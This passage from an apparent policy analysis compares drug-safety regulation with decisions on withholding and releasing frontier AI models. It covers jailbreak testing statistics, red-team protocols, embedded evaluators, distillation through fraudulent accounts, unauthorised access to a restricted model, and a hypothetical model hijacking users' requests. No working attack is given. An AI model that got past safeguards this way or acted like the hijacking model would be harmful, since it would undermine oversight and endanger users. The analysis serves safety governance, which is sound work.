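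Nissen rejected the result, telling CardioExchange that Duke had used files supplied by GSK, so it was "a foregone conclusion that they would get a similar answer". He preferred the meta-analyses, including the FDA's own, which he said showed a 40% to 80% increase in heart attacks. His objection is partly fair, because Duke could not find events missing from the files, but it would have found recorded events that the original team had overlooked. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer acting on his own initiative, also questioned the review's reliability. A colleague at the agency replied that Marciniak had presented an earlier analysis of RECORD as blinded when it was not, according to BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013).

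The FDA removed the limits on prescribing and supply in November 2013. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes Woodcock's explanation that "our level of concern is considerably reduced". The wording was careful, because the agency had less reason to worry but no proof of safety. It still required manufacturers to train doctors about the heart risks. Citeline's *FDA Polled Review Staff On Avandia REMS Changes* says the agency's reviewers would have ended the programme.

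That happened in December 2015, when the FDA (2015) stated that the manufacturers had done the training and that monitoring had found no new safety information. Because so few patients were still taking rosiglitazone, the lack of new information was weak evidence about its safety. Most doctors did not return to the drug, and AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions, but Most Find Action Moot* described the change as having little practical effect. Nissen had predicted this, saying that "effectively, Avandia is gone".

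Later evidence partly supported the critics. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained individual patient records from 33 trials, which GSK had made available to researchers. Rosiglitazone raised the odds of heart attack, heart failure or death by 33% (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%). Most of the increase came from heart failure, already a known effect of the drug. For heart attacks alone, the estimated increase was 17%, with an interval from an 8% reduction to a 51% increase.

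The FDA's narrower statement, that the data did not demonstrate more heart attacks, therefore still holds up reasonably well. But Duke's main measure had not included heart failure, so a reassuring result was little evidence about the heart as a whole. Wallach and colleagues also found more heart attacks in the individual records than in GSK's published summaries for 26 of the 29 trials they could compare, which means outsiders who had worked only from the summaries had been missing heart attacks.

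Because of the dispute, manufacturers of new diabetes drugs had to run large heart safety trials, according to AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*. One of these trials unexpectedly showed that a newer class of drug protects against heart failure.

### Clozapine and the cost of compulsory blood tests

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. The Medical Letter (2025), a bulletin for prescribers, says that doctors generally consider it the most effective drug for the disease and that it lowers the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a loss of white blood cells that may leave patients to die of infection if nobody notices it in time.

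American patients taking clozapine needed regular blood tests from 1989, when the FDA approved the drug, and an FDA safety program (REMS) introduced in 2015 covered all versions of it. The tests were weekly at first, then every two weeks, and eventually monthly. HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025) explains that the results went into a database, which pharmacists had to check before supplying the drug. If a result was missing, a patient with a severe mental illness could be left without medicine.

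The FDA (2025) asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how consistently they did the tests. It studied 20 years of data with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own network of health records. There was still a risk, which was highest in the first 18 weeks of treatment and lower afterwards, but never zero. Doctors' knowledge had improved, because training and guidelines covered the risk much more widely than in 1989.

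In November 2024 the FDA's advisers generally agreed that doctors should continue the blood tests for clozapine, but saw no further need for a central programme to collect the results or train doctors. Patients and carers told the advisers that the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment. FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) announced on 24 February that nobody would have to take part any longer, and the programme formally closed on 13 June. Doctors and patients had campaigned for this for years, in what Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) called "a long and determined advocacy effort".

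The FDA kept the safety advice but stopped enforcing it. The label still carries the agency's most prominent kind of warning and recommends the same tests. But the ASCP, a society of psychopharmacologists, pointed out to its members that pharmacies can now supply clozapine without knowing the patient's blood count, and that doctors can decide on monitoring based on each patient's needs. That makes sense for someone who has taken clozapine safely for ten years and refuses more blood tests, but a patient in the second month runs a much greater risk if a careless doctor skips them.

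To judge whether ending enforcement was right, one would want to compare the number of deaths the compulsory reports prevented, beyond those that doctors' ordinary care would have prevented, with the number of people who suffered or died because the programme kept them from an unusually effective drug. The FDA's announcement gives neither number. It reports no rate of neutropenia, no count of patients who went without treatment and no figure for how often doctors do the tests, although that was one of the FDA's own questions. The advisers discussed the underlying studies in public, so the decision did not rest on secret evidence. Still, the published evidence that the restriction harmed patients is mostly testimony.

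Kuntz (2025), in *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS*, reported that the programme had ceased all operations. These included the central collection of blood counts, which would have been the simplest way to learn whether doctors now test less often. The FDA will have to rely on health records and voluntary reports of side effects instead. It could have dropped the rule that blocked supplies and kept collecting results for a year or two, though doctors would still have had to do the paperwork.

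### Which harms a registry can detect

Natalizumab's registry was informative partly because PML is rare, severe and easy to connect with the drug. In RECORD, about 27 in 1,000 patients on the standard drugs had a heart attack, compared with 31 in 1,000 on rosiglitazone. If that difference was real, rosiglitazone caused about 4 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, more than the 2 cases of PML per 1,000 reported with natalizumab by 2012. Yet a registry of rosiglitazone patients alone could hardly have detected it, because researchers could not have separated the 4 extra heart attacks from the 27 that would have happened anyway. For a common harm, researchers need a comparison group, preferably one assigned at random.

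Harm from AI models is often more like the heart attacks. Companies suffer cyberattacks every day, and a victim usually can't tell whether the attacker used a particular model, a different one or none. A developer that hosts the model can search its own records for signs of an attack, an advantage drug regulators lack, but it can't see what users did with the answers.

The TOUCH registry covered the patients who might get PML, whereas a trusted access programme for an AI model keeps out the people most likely to cause harm. The programme's records can show how useful the model is to defenders, how often its safeguards block honest work, and how often someone steals an approved account, but not what criminals would do after a general release.

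A developer would learn more from a registry that continued after access widened, as TOUCH did when natalizumab returned to the market. For the first few months of a general release, the developer could require customers to verify their identity before using the riskiest capabilities. It could also make large customers' continued access depend on regular reports of suspected misuse, as in TOUCH's third step. Anthropic stores traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which provides part of such a record. But PML became much more common only after two years of treatment, so a developer looking for slow patterns of misuse would have to keep at least a summary of the traffic for longer than a month.

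## What evidence should be required before access is widened

The table compares the four AI cases with one drug from each group of drug cases.

| Case | Stated danger | Condition set in advance | What changed | Who judged | What became public | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, withheld in February 2019 and released in November | Fake news, impersonation, spam | None at first; later, no evidence of harm | Little sign of misuse; small gain over the previous version; a public copy | OpenAI | Its reasons and some test results | 9 months |
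| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted in April 2026; Fable 5, a model of the same class, released in June | Hacking | "Progress" on safeguards, with no figure | New classifiers | Anthropic | Its own and outside testers' results | 9 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, suspended on 12 June 2026 and restored on 1 July | A jailbreak, among other reasons | None | A classifier against that jailbreak; closer cooperation with the government | US Commerce Department | Anthropic's account, but no government test results | 19 days |
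| GPT-5.6, limited on 26 June 2026 and released on 9 July | Hacking | None | Tighter safeguards | OpenAI, after a government review | Two system cards, but no US government findings | 13 days |
| Makena, approved in 2011 and removed in 2023 | It might not help babies | A second trial had to confirm the benefit | The trial found no benefit | The FDA, after a public hearing | Trial results, arguments and advisers' votes | 12 years |
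| Natalizumab, withdrawn in February 2005 and returned in June 2006 | A deadly brain infection | No stated limit on the risk | An estimate of the risk and a compulsory registry | The FDA, after its advisers voted | The estimate, its gaps and the new conditions | 16 months |

Before anyone tests a withheld model, its developer should publish the test and the pass mark, because a developer that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can pass any model. The FDA named in advance a trial that the drug Makena had to pass, and Makena failed it. In the four AI cases, no outsider could have said beforehand which result would keep the model restricted. All four ended in wider access, which may have been justified. The choice of test should depend on what the developer says has changed since it withheld the model.

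### Better safeguards

A developer that relies on better safeguards should let at least two outside expert teams attack the exact version it plans to sell, for 20 working days. If either team gets the model to complete a realistic attack, the developer should fix the problem and restart the 20 days. The teams should know the wording of the developer's rules, as the British institute's testers did with GPT-5.6, because determined attackers will work much of it out. To be fair to the developer, the teams should use ordinary customer accounts and lose an account whenever the developer's monitoring catches them. They should also attack the old safeguards, to show how much has changed.

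Twenty working days is longer than testers usually get, but it is feasible. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. It notes that the British institute and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

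GPT-5.6 would probably have failed this test, because the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round. Fable 5 might have passed, but Anthropic released it after the institute had spent only a few days on its launch safeguards.

### What a test that finds nothing can establish

Anthropic reported that contestants had attacked a stand-in for Fable 5 for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. To see how reassuring that is, suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000r). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

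e^(−1,000r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/1,000.

A clean result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. After a general release, 10,000 people might each spend ten hours attacking the model, or 100,000 hours in all. At that upper limit, they would find about 300 jailbreaks. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 300, and attackers need only one if somebody publishes it. To bring the limit down to one jailbreak per 100,000 hours, testers would have to spend 300,000 hours without finding any, which is a year's full-time work for about 150 people.

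The same shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, also works for attempts. All 2,000 submissions in Anthropic's private competition against Fable 5 failed, so up to about 0.15% of similar submissions might succeed, or 150 in 100,000.

Both calculations assume a constant rate, but the rate can rise as attackers learn, share partial successes, and automate whatever works. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one of its attacks, so the first four days would have looked like evidence of safety. The rate can also fall if the developer blocks each new technique quickly.

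The calculations also assume that the testers are as able as the attackers, but a thousand hours of testing by amateurs may reveal almost nothing about what a skilled group could do in fifty. Anthropic's public contestants also worked under restrictions that real attackers would not face. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 had a 0% success rate after fixes, yet the British institute's experts still got past the model's safeguards.

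The method works better for drugs because one patient's infection does not make the next more likely, whereas a published jailbreak helps every later attacker. When the FDA first approved natalizumab, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for at least a year, and nobody had recognised a case of the brain infection PML among them. Three divided by 1,100 gives an upper limit of 2.7 cases per 1,000 patients. By 2012 doctors had reported 2.1 per 1,000. The rate stayed within the limit partly by luck, because the risk rises after two years of treatment.

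When a test finds no universal jailbreak, the developer should report the result as the minimum effort an attack would require, such as "ten experts failed for 20 days", and state the experts' advantages and handicaps. This supports a narrower conclusion than "no universal jailbreak found", but one that outsiders can use.

### A smaller risk than feared

A developer that thinks it overestimated the danger should run a randomised experiment comparing people who have the model with people who don't. It should first write down the smallest increase in the success rate that would worry it. Suppose 20% of participants can complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task without the model, and the developer would worry if 40% could with it. The experiment would then need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Anthropic's chemical weapons study, which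 compared seven chemists with three, was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

The developer should pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval lies below the worrying increase. Otherwise a tiny study could pass by finding "no significant difference". The re-examined RECORD trial, for example, found no clear increase in heart attacks with rosiglitazone but could not rule out a 59% rise. If the model makes no difference, a study with 80 people per group would typically have an upper end of about 12 percentage points, well below the worrying increase of 20. Participants should include experts as well as novices, and they should use the model without its safeguards because the study is meant to measure the danger of the model itself.

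### Time for defenders to prepare

If a developer argues that defenders have had time to prepare, it should measure how many flaws have been fixed rather than how many months have passed. An outside body could draw a random sample of the serious flaws that the model found in a published list of important programs, such as browsers and operating systems. It might require that software makers have fixed 90% of them and that most users have installed the fixes. It should then search the same programs again with the same model and budget. If the second search finds as many serious flaws as the first, attackers will still find plenty. By Anthropic's last count before it released Fable 5, maintainers had fixed about a seventh of the serious flaws it had reported, far short of this standard.

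*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how long such a head start should last. The players are a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses how many weeks only the defender will have access to a new model. The defender and attacker then race over each software flaw. Each attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that the step succeeds.

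- The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually over about nine weeks.
- The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week while unpatched machines remain. Once a patch ships, the attacker can instead study it to work out the flaw.

If a step has a 31% chance of success each week, it takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the paper's estimates for two Claude models, gives these average times. (They leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch.)

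| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A better model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker has fewer steps, so giving it to both doubles the attacker's lead, from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has it, the patch comes first. How well the defender does therefore depends mainly on how much better its model is than the attacker's, and withholding the new model from everyone also gives up that advantage.

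The lab weighs the harm it prevents by waiting against what it loses by waiting. Landolt and colleagues count one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw as 1 unit of damage, and each week of delay as a loss of 0.05 units to the lab. With two flaws, the best head start for the defender is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this leaves the defender 3.48 units better off, while the lab loses 1.2 units. The frequency of attacks falls by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

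However, 168 days shouldn't be treated as a fixed schedule, because nobody measured the weekly chances of success. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test scores while playing five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Five roles played by one language model can easily share the same mistake, so their agreement adds little. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates to reflect the disagreement within the panel, some head start remained best in 80% to 95% of runs, but this doesn't test whether the panel's estimates were right.

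The value assigned to the cost of delay has no factual basis either. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best policy was to wait for only part of the period. The number of flaws matters just as much. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start halves to 12 weeks, and real software has thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify a good strategy but not a precise duration.

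Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it restricted Mythos Preview, sooner than either optimum in the game. This doesn't show that Anthropic released it too early, because Fable 5 had safeguards and the game has none. The game also leaves out competition between labs. Its more useful finding is that the outcome depends most on how quickly the defender writes and tests patches. A developer might therefore protect people better by paying overworked maintainers than by extending the restriction by a few weeks.

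### A capability that rivals already offer

The argument that rivals already have the capability is sound if attackers can get an equivalent model today, at a similar price and without much more skill, and are likely to keep that access. To test this, an outside team should compare the new model with rivals' models on the hardest tasks the new one can do, with the rivals' safeguards switched on.

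OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well. The comparison was apt because people could already download those rivals and nobody could recall them. It also suggests that the baseline had become worrying, since models without enforceable safeguards had nearly matched a closed one. A developer has an obvious reason to emphasize that similar models are already available rather than that the baseline is worrying.

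A forecast that rivals will soon catch up is a much weaker argument for widening access. The same paper cites an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. DeepSeek put the lag of its V4 model at three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If expecting rivals to catch up within a year were enough to justify wider access, developers would hardly ever have a reason to withhold a model.

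Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two labs each hold a dangerous model, and each expects the other to release soon. Each concludes that its own release would add little risk, so both release, although the public would have been safer if both had waited. The same reasoning can weaken safeguards. If one lab's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, a second lab can argue that stopping 94% makes little difference, and a third can say the same of 93%. Labs could justify almost any release through a series of such comparisons, even if they made each one honestly.

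To prevent this, every lab could measure added risk from the same fixed date, such as the start of the year, and count all the labs' releases since then. One outside body should make the comparisons for all of them, since no single lab has a reason to track the total. The rule would need an exception for when someone else has released equally capable open weights, because withholding a hosted model after that protects few people. Even then, the lab should publish the total risk beside the small amount it says it is adding.

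### Benefits that need wider access

If a developer's case for widening access rests on unexpectedly large benefits, it should show that restricted access can't deliver them. A lottery would be a good way to do this. The developer would invite applications from ordinary customers who don't qualify for its trusted access programme, admit half of them at random and make the rest wait two months. Comparing the two groups would show what access achieved, and would avoid the problem in Mosk's study, where Anthropic had picked the firms.

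This is feasible, since Anthropic invited about 150 new organisations at once in June. The developer and someone who earns nothing from the release should agree in advance how large a benefit would justify the risk.

### Written arguments and fixed criteria

A safety case makes a developer connect each test to a claim, so a reader can see which claims are untested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some European rules already require companies to give their reasons for deploying a model. But two companies can currently publish equally careful arguments and accept very different risks. The paper also asks how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them.

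The developer also writes its own safety case and can leave out awkward evidence, so an outsider needs to review it. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that AI automates AI research. METR (2026) published its review of the February report in May, with an original version and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make.

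METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two groups with access to much of the same private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is too vague to trigger a decision. A threshold for widening access should be specific enough that hostile and friendly readers would agree on whether it has been met.

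Toh and Jain also sensibly place the burden of proof on the developer. Until the developer demonstrates that a system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access its category allows or moves provisionally to a stricter category. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by delaying an unwelcome test.

### How much outside testers need to see

Testers who can only send requests to a model may be unable to tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is merely refusing to use it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

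| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full, including internal activity and retraining | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

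By this standard, a developer that wants to release a model it has called dangerous would need the highest level, because the decision depends on the results. With deeper access, someone could learn how the classifiers fail and leak the details, and the developer must spare staff to supervise. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms could manage most of these problems, as they do in other industries, but do not test how well such measures would work at an AI company.

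*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how far an auditor has to trust the company. It defines four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. It recommends that the most advanced developers soon reach the second. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so even a good audit still depends partly on the company's honesty.

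The paper also argues that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which could happen within days. This suits safeguards, because their test results go out of date quickly. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have expertise in auditing but also a stake in its growth.

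### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as an employee, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and the design of its models.

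METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had broader rights over this report and could redact any information that was not already public. The assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

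Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Closer access may have given METR better evidence but less freedom to share it, though two reports on different subjects can't establish a pattern.

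OpenAI chose four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

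Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The bigger problem for decisions about wider access is that OpenAI's pilots were not set up to find out whether criminals can get past the safeguards on a public model. They concentrate on whether models act against their developers' intentions during training and internal use. A team with the same access could study those safeguards too, and report before the company commits to a launch date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version shortly before release come too late for some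 dangers.

The assessors would also need some influence over the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if findings have little influence on developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses payment for its assessments but accepts access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor that criticises a company too harshly could still lose its access.

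An evaluator may have a more direct financial interest in widening access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps clients adopt AI, so it may earn more when powerful models reach more customers. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what assessors may see or how they should report.

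Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies.

### An agency with the power to refuse

An agency modelled on the FDA would have more power than any assessor, because developers could not offer a sufficiently dangerous model to the public without the agency's approval. It could demand evidence that a company would rather keep private, approve a model only for certain users, and order new tests. Toh and Jain consider developers fast but unverified, and regulators authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body that certifies models against published tests.

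The most common objection is that agency review would be too slow. The FDA took four years to remove Makena after the second trial failed, far longer than an AI model stays current. A deadline of 30 days, the longest period of early access in the US executive order of June 2026, would help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic release would let models go on sale before the agency had finished reviewing them, while an automatic block could keep them off the market indefinitely if the agency were understaffed. A reasonable compromise would keep the model in restricted access until the agency decides, so that vetted defenders could use it in the meantime.

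An agency should not publish a working jailbreak, but it could publish the pass mark, how many hours the testers worked, the result and its reasoning. The Commerce Department could presumably have published some of its evidence on Fable 5 in this way without helping attackers.

Critics also fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates or the politicians who appoint its leaders. AI companies employ many of the people who understand these models, so the agency would recruit from them and lose staff to them. Independent advisers would only partly solve this problem. The FDA's advisers could not stop it from approving the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, but their votes and resignations made their disagreement public.

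The hardest objection to answer is that an AI agency would have only weak measurements to base its approvals on. The FDA can check whether patients lived longer, but an AI agency would mostly have to rely on substitutes, such as the share of test attacks that a classifier blocks. Official approval could make a poor measurement look better than it is. The agency should therefore approve only a particular version of a model with particular safeguards, for a few months at a time, and require the developer to collect evidence about actual misuse before the approval can be renewed.

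## Whether a wider release can be reversed

A developer can risk being wrong about a release if it can reverse the release. That depends on whether anyone can stop people from using the model and undo the harm already done, and on whether those who can stop its use will do so.

| Form of access | Can anyone stop it? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Is anyone likely to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted partner access | Yes, if the developer knows who is using the model | Partly, by repairing the flaws that users found | Fairly likely, since few customers lose out |
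| Hosted model on general release | Yes, within hours | Partly, but copied abilities remain | Less likely as more customers depend on it |
| Open weights | No | Partly, by strengthening defences | Nobody can |
| Drug on general sale | Yes, for future supplies | Often not, for patients already injured | A regulator can, but may take years |

A release of open weights, such as GPT-2's, can't be reversed, because nobody can recall them. Their safeguards are also easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite one experiment that removed safeguards with only about a hundred training examples, and another in which retraining on harmless material weakened them. They also mention a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act as models improved, but any such action would come too late for models already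 published.

### What remains after a shutdown

Anthropic cut off Fable 5's users within hours of the Commerce Department's order in June. But a week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost access. Constantin thought access depended on the export rule rather than the merits of each user.

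Companies also access models indirectly. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether their own software or an intermediary might still be sending requests to the suspended models. Cloud companies that host a model therefore have to cooperate in any shutdown. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud platform has specific terms for revoking access to Claude Mythos and Fable.

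Switching off a model does not remove what people have already learned from it. If criminals had been first to find the Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview, they would have kept that knowledge and any working exploits after losing the model. Only repairs would have protected Firefox's users. A shutdown can slow repairs if defenders also lose the model, as Mythos 5's users did in June.

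Organisations can also keep habits they formed around a model. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a procedure for withdrawing AI systems that includes checking for altered data and for shortcuts that staff still use. After a system is withdrawn, the procedure would also let people challenge decisions made with its help.

### Abilities copied into other models

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can put some of a hosted model's abilities beyond its developer's control. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, it described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed the largest to Alibaba, with over 151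 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

At that peak rate, a rival could have collected about 9 million exchanges in the three days before Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic has not reported anything on that scale, and Fable 5 had a classifier against distillation. Still, a few days can be enough to copy something useful.

A distilled model may be much weaker than the original, but it does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If the rival then publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done with some of their models, nobody can withdraw the abilities it copied.

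Anthropic competes with these companies and has asked American lawmakers to penalise them, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind its figures. But its report offers some evidence that safeguards and restricted access help. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic detected no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, though it may have missed some.

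### Resold access

Much of this copying depends on a trade in access to American models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who serve customers in mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. The customers include students, professors and hobbyists, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models.

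Banning accounts has a limited effect on this trade. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. Uren thought the June export controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of Fable and Mythos, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models. A developer can shut off a hosted model for all customers much more reliably than it can keep out a determined one.

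### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

Restricted access should make a release easier to reverse, because the developer has approved every user. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, and SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions supporting screenshots and a live demonstration.

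One member of the group worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that this person's access and leaked information about the company's practices helped the group guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch.

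Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It does not seem to have published the outcome, so the report is credible but only partly confirmed.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have got in, but offered no evidence. If each approved person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 200 people (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and about 86% with 2,000.

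None of these accounts suggests that anyone took the model's weights. The group was using a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew which access to close.

### Why a developer might not act

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) examines how AI companies could restrict or withdraw models already in use. It notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers depended on either, and the paper raises the concern that companies would hesitate more once customers had built products on their models.

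A company that withdraws a model loses revenue, and perhaps customers, to rivals that keep theirs on sale. It may also break uptime commitments in its contracts. But most of the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale would fall on other people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model for a week would cost the developer $100 million and its customers $200 million. Leaving it on carries a 10% chance of a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage. That is an expected loss of $500 million, more than the $300 million total cost of suspension, so suspension is better for society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost reputation, its own expected loss is $50 million. That is less than the $100 million it would lose by suspending the model, so it saves money by leaving the model on.

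Planning can reduce the cost of acting. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction: blocking certain users, limiting how much people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. A company is more likely to use a mild measure quickly than a drastic one. The paper also recommends:

- deciding in advance what will trigger each restriction and who may order it;
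- preparing a substitute, such as an older model, for customers who would be in danger without one;
- writing the right to restrict access into contracts, with exceptions to any guarantee of service.

In one of the invented scenarios in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. The security team's leader shuts it down without waking the chief executive, because the plan allows it. The paper adds that if customers' systems come to depend on a model in a way that prevents a safe shutdown, the developer should fix that before the model continues any safety-relevant work.

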